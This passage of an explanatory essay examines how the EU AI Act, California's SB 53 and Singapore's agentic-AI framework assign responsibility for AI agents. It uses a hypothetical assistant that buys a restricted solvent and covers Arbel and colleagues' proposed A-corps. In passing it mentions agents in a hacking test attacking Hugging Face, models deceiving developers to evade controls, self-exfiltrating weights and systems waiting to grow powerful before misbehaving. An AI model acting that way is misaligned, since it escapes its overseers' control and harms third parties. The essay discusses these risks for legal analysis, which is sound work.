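The rules for models began to apply on 2 August 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. Lawmakers have since amended the Act, and EduVerse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces part of the consolidated text of 27 July 2026. The amendments postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The delay makes little difference to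 the purchasing company, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring and credit scoring but not buying office supplies.

### California's threshold

California's SB 53 is mainly about models. The governor signed it in September 2025, and Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives its starting date as 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained using more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer.

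Most of the duties fall on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report with each new or substantially modified model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

The California statute's general definition of an "artificial intelligence model" is almost the same as the EU's definition of an "AI system". Both describe a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs that can influence its surroundings. California then adds conditions about training that narrow the definition to the largest models. A notes file and a company card add no training, so they can't turn an assistant into a new frontier model. A developer might release a much more powerful scaffold for an old model, and the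 statute leaves each large developer to explain in its framework when a model has changed enough to need another report.

SB 53 takes some account of the scaffold. A developer "deploys" a model when it lets a third party combine the model with other software, and harm from that combination can count if the model materially contributed. But the law is about catastrophes, so a risk qualifies only if a single incident could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The incident must also involve certain conduct, such as a cyberattack or theft without meaningful human oversight.

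The word "single" is hard to apply when many copies of a model are running. If 1,000 instances each steal $2 million from a different bank, the thefts pass the threshold when counted as one incident, with a total of $2 billion, but fall far short when counted separately. The definitions in SB 53 don't refer to instances or subagents, or specify when their actions add up to one incident. A court might look for a common plan, but the instances could also have made the same mistake independently because they had the same weights.

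Arbel and colleagues notice a related problem in SB 53, which requires large developers to consider whether a model might evade human control but doesn't explain how to attribute the evasion when a system spans millions of instances. The reporting rule is somewhat more flexible because it covers incidents involving "one or more" of a developer's frontier models. If two companies' models are involved in an incident, each company has duties only for its own models.

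These definitions could affect whether OpenAI had to report the attack on Hugging Face under SB 53. The law has four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The attack caused no known injuries, so the duty to report it would probably depend on the fourth kind, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This kind excludes tests designed to produce such deception, but the agents were in a test of hacking skill, so the exclusion may not apply. It is also unclear how many of the 1,200 agents would have to deceive OpenAI before "a frontier model" had done so.

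According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, amendments limited some kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. By January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers the law covers, but it is not required to consider the definition of an incident.

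### Guidance for agents

Singapore has written guidance specifically for agents. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) announced it in January, and the current version dates from May and was updated in June. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) lists an agent's components as a model, instructions, memory, planning, tools and the protocols that connect them. The May version added controls and logging to the list. Together, these components are close to the configured system, or *M* and *H* in Zhu and Cai's notation.

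IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, distinguishes an agent's "action-space", which is what its tools and permissions allow it to do, from its autonomy, which depends on its instructions and how closely people supervise it. If the company took away the purchasing assistant's card, its action-space would shrink, though the model would be the same. Telling it to use its own judgement about suppliers would give it more autonomy, even with the same tools. IMDA also describes having a person approve only critical steps, such as payments above a set amount, much like the company's $500 limit.

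Singapore's framework for agentic AI describes an agentic system as one or more agents, but also allows one agent to call another as a tool. A subagent that negotiates with a supplier could therefore count as a second agent or as one of the first agent's tools. The classification matters little because people remain accountable either way. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that following the framework is voluntary, but that organisations are legally accountable for what their agents do, including agents they get from another company.

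IMDA recommends that organisations agree in advance who is responsible for what, both internally and with outside suppliers. It also recommends procedures for managing changes, because small ones can have large effects in a complex system. Emptying the purchasing assistant's notes file would be one such change.

Other governments are working on similar guidance. The Australian Government's *Agentic AI addendum* lists models, memory and retrieval among the technologies developers use to build agents. Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI* reports that the French data protection authority has published a note on agents, and mentions commentary from the British and Spanish authorities.

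### Twenty litres of solvent

Suppose the purchasing company, which has offices in Germany and California, built its assistant from another firm's frontier model, its own notes file and its own payment tool. The office manager asks for something to remove old glue from a floor. The notes contain the line "Supplier D: solvents, no permit needed", which was true of a mild product the company bought in spring. The model orders twenty litres of a stronger solvent for $380. Businesses need a permit to buy this solvent, and the company doesn't have one. The payment is under the $500 limit, so the scaffold lets it through.

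The rules apply as follows:

| Rule | The model's developer | The purchasing company |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Must document the model and inform companies that build on it | Is both provider and deployer of the assistant, and must design it so that people who deal with it know it is an AI system, unless that is obvious |
| SB 53 | Must publish its framework and model report, but need not report this purchase | Has no duties as a frontier developer, because it trained no frontier model |
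| Singapore's framework, if the company chooses to follow it | Should agree with its customers who is responsible for what | Should limit the assistant's tools, require approval for risky actions and monitor it |
| Ordinary law on purchases and permits | May owe the company something under their contract | Probably answers for buying the solvent without a permit |

Ordinary law probably matters most here. The order is in the company's name and was paid for with its card, and the solvent is in its building. The permit authority can pursue the company without finding out whether the model, the notes or the retrieval system caused the mistake. The AI-specific rules require documents, warnings and reports, but they don't settle who bears the cost of this purchase.

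Some offences require a person to have known or intended something. The manager didn't know that the assistant would buy a restricted solvent, and the developer knew nothing about the order, so a prosecutor may have nobody to charge if the offence requires knowledge. In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose holding the people and companies that design and use AI systems to objective standards, such as reasonable care, which don't depend on what the software intended. The question would then be whether the company should have had a person check orders for chemicals.

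Another gap concerns how the company and the developer share the cost. The company might argue that the model should have checked the permit rules, while the developer might blame the false note. They could repeat the job to find out. These invented results show how many of twenty runs ended in a purchase of the restricted solvent:

| | With the note | Without the note |
|---|---|---|
| The company's model | 18 | 1 |
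| Another firm's model | 3 | 1 |

The note and the model both contributed, since either deleting the line or using the other model would have prevented most of the purchases. The AI-specific rules don't specify how to divide the cost. The contract might, if the two firms anticipated the problem. Otherwise, a court would need the notes as they stood on the day of the order and access to the same version of the model, which the developer may have withdrawn by then.

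The case would be even harder if the assistant had hired an outside purchasing service that ran its own models and paid from its own account. Supplier D might then have an email address and a card number but not know which company the order was for.

### Putting a name to each action

Thin identity links an AI system's action to the person or company answerable for it, and is meant to solve that last problem. Arbel and colleagues compare it to the rules that require banks to identify their customers. They expect some people to make the link hard to find, since anyone whose AI system causes harm may be liable for that harm. Starting a new instance of a model is also far easier than stealing a person's identity or setting up a shell company.

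*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving identifiers to individual instances of AI systems, such as one chat session. Each identifier would come with information for people who deal with that instance. Supplier D could use that information to find out which company runs the assistant, whether anyone has certified it, and whom to contact if it starts ordering solvent every hour.

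An identifier can be useful without a decision on how many agents there are. The toner order could have one identifier for the whole job or one for each of its six calls, and investigators would trace it to the same company either way. But supplier D couldn't tell from an identifier alone whether the assistant had authority to buy solvent, and a dishonest operator could leave the identifier out or copy someone else's. Arbel and colleagues think proposals like this could provide thin identity but not the thick identity they want, which is meant to let penalties reach the AI processes that share a goal.

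### A company run by software

Their own proposal, the company owned by people and run by AI systems, is meant to provide both. They call it an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. It would be a legal person that can own property, make contracts and be sued, and it would work roughly like this:

1. The owner registers the A-corp, discloses who owns it and gives it some money.
2. An AI system receives a master key, a secret code that lets it spend the A-corp's money and sign contracts for it.
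3. That system can issue more limited credentials, called tokens, to other AI systems. One might allow purchases up to $100, and another might allow its holder only to read settings.
4. Before accepting an order, a seller checks the token against a public registry.
5. If the token is valid, the order is legally the A-corp's own act. The A-corp can't escape by arguing that one of its subagents misbehaved, because the law doesn't recognise the subagent at all.

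In the solvent case, the registry could show that the assistant's token covers stationery but not chemicals, and the sale would fail. If the token did cover chemicals, the A-corp would be the buyer and the permit authority could trace its owner. Nobody would have to decide whether the model that placed the order was the same agent as the one that wrote the note.

These rules strengthen the incentive that Arbel and colleagues rely on to give each A-corp one coherent set of goals. The holder of the master key has no legal identity, so it can't go to court if a system it trusted spends the money on something else. Systems with different goals could still work for the A-corp under narrow tokens. The A-corp might reward them by letting them use some of its computing power for their own projects.

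Arbel and colleagues think A-corps would also make it less useful for a model to copy its weights to an outside computer, because the copy would need computing power and sellers would prefer customers they could sue. This assumes the copy can't steal computing power or find a seller who doesn't check who is buying.

Arbel and colleagues doubt that enough people would adopt A-corps voluntarily. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle has no chance to check its registration beforehand, and some buyers and sellers prefer anonymity. They would therefore eventually require AI agents that act in public to use A-corps, and require businesses to check the agents' credentials. A business that failed to check might share liability for harm the agent caused. A lighter version of the requirement would apply only in areas such as finance and health care.

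No such registry exists yet, though much of the technology it would need does. Web browsers already check websites' certificates in a similar way. Wyoming and Tennessee also have laws that recognise organisations governed by software.

### What the owner stands to lose

Arbel and colleagues would by default give an A-corp's owners limited liability, as ordinary companies do, partly to encourage people to use the new form. An owner would normally lose no more than the stake in the A-corp. This could weaken the owner's reasons to take care. Suppose a precaution costs $c$ and lowers the probability of a loss $L$ by $\Delta p$. If the A-corp has assets of $K$, and the owner cares only about money, the precaution is worth paying for when

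$$\Delta p \times \min(L, K) > c$$

Suppose the purchasing company faces a possible loss of $40,000, and a yearly permit check costs $1,000 and lowers the chance of that loss by five percentage points. If the company is liable for everything, the check saves it an average of $2,000 and is worth buying. If it runs the assistant through an A-corp with $5,000, the check saves only $250. The AI systems in charge face the same limit, because a court can't take more from the A-corp than it has.

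Arbel and colleagues note that courts can already make owners pay if the owners put too little money into a company or use it to hide fraud. Owners would also remain liable for wrongs they directly ordered. Arbel and colleagues would consider unlimited liability if experience shows that limited liability, the default, works badly. A requirement to hold enough money or insurance for the work in hand would also help, but someone would first have to estimate the possible losses.

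### Objections to the A-corp

Arbel and colleagues dismiss the objection that software can't fear a fine, since their argument depends only on how systems behave.

A more worrying possibility is that an AI system might behave well only until it is powerful enough to misbehave. An A-corp could help it gain that power by giving it a lawful way to become rich. Arbel and colleagues answer that a system with bad aims would look for resources anyway, and that authorities could at least see and confiscate an A-corp's assets. They add that lawful trade would make rebellion less attractive, and that other A-corps that benefit from the legal order would have reason to defend it. These replies are most convincing while courts can still enforce their judgments, but the worry is about a system strong enough to ignore them. Arbel and colleagues accept that A-corps can't solve the whole problem.

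A-corps might also gradually take over much of the economy from people. The reply is that without A-corps, the profits from automation might well go to a few AI companies, whereas governments can tax A-corps and redistribute the money. Voters could also keep A-corps out of critical sectors. Both measures require governments to remain willing to act against organisations that may by then provide a large share of their tax revenue.

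The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued for banning businesses run by algorithms, because he expects them to be useful mostly for crime. They might also move to whichever country regulates them least. Arbel and colleagues think governments could prevent this by controlling access to computing power and to large markets such as the United States.

### Keeping responsibility with people and firms

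Many legal scholars see no need for a new legal person. Balkin, whom Arbel and colleagues quote, wrote in 2015 that the key question is "how to allocate rights and duties among human beings" when machines cause benefits or injuries. In *Responsible AI Agents* (2025), Deven Desai and Mark Riedl argue that existing technical and commercial systems restrain much bad behaviour by agents, and that responsibility should stay with people and the firms that deploy them. On this view, the solvent case can be settled without a theory of agency, because the company chose the model, connected it to a card, and decided that nobody would check orders under $500.

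Maarten Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, adds that agents still need constant human consultation, which weakens the case for treating them as legal persons. Arbel and colleagues consider that observation out of date, and agents have become more independent since. But the case for holding firms responsible doesn't depend on agents being weak, because a company can be liable for a very capable assistant just as it can for a very capable employee.

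Strict liability makes a company pay for the harm its AI assistant causes, whether or not the company was careless. This can discourage harmful uses even when no precaution would reduce the harm. Suppose the assistant saves the company $10,000 a year but causes an average of $15,000 a year in unavoidable harm to others. If the company has to pay for all of it, it loses $5,000 a year and has a reason to stop using the assistant or restrict it to safer jobs. This works even if the assistant doesn't respond to penalties. Arbel and colleagues object that when nobody could have prevented the harm at a reasonable cost, making the owner pay deters nothing and may seem unfair, but their claim about deterrence overlooks the owner's choice of whether to use the assistant.

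Strict liability can also discourage useful systems, because a company may have to pay for harm while most of the benefits go to its customers. And it works only if someone can find the company and it can pay. An owner may be abroad, bankrupt or dead while a copy of the assistant keeps running on prepaid computing time. Compulsory insurance would give victims someone to claim from, but without thin identity they might never learn which insurer to ask. A payout also wouldn't stop the copy from placing more orders.
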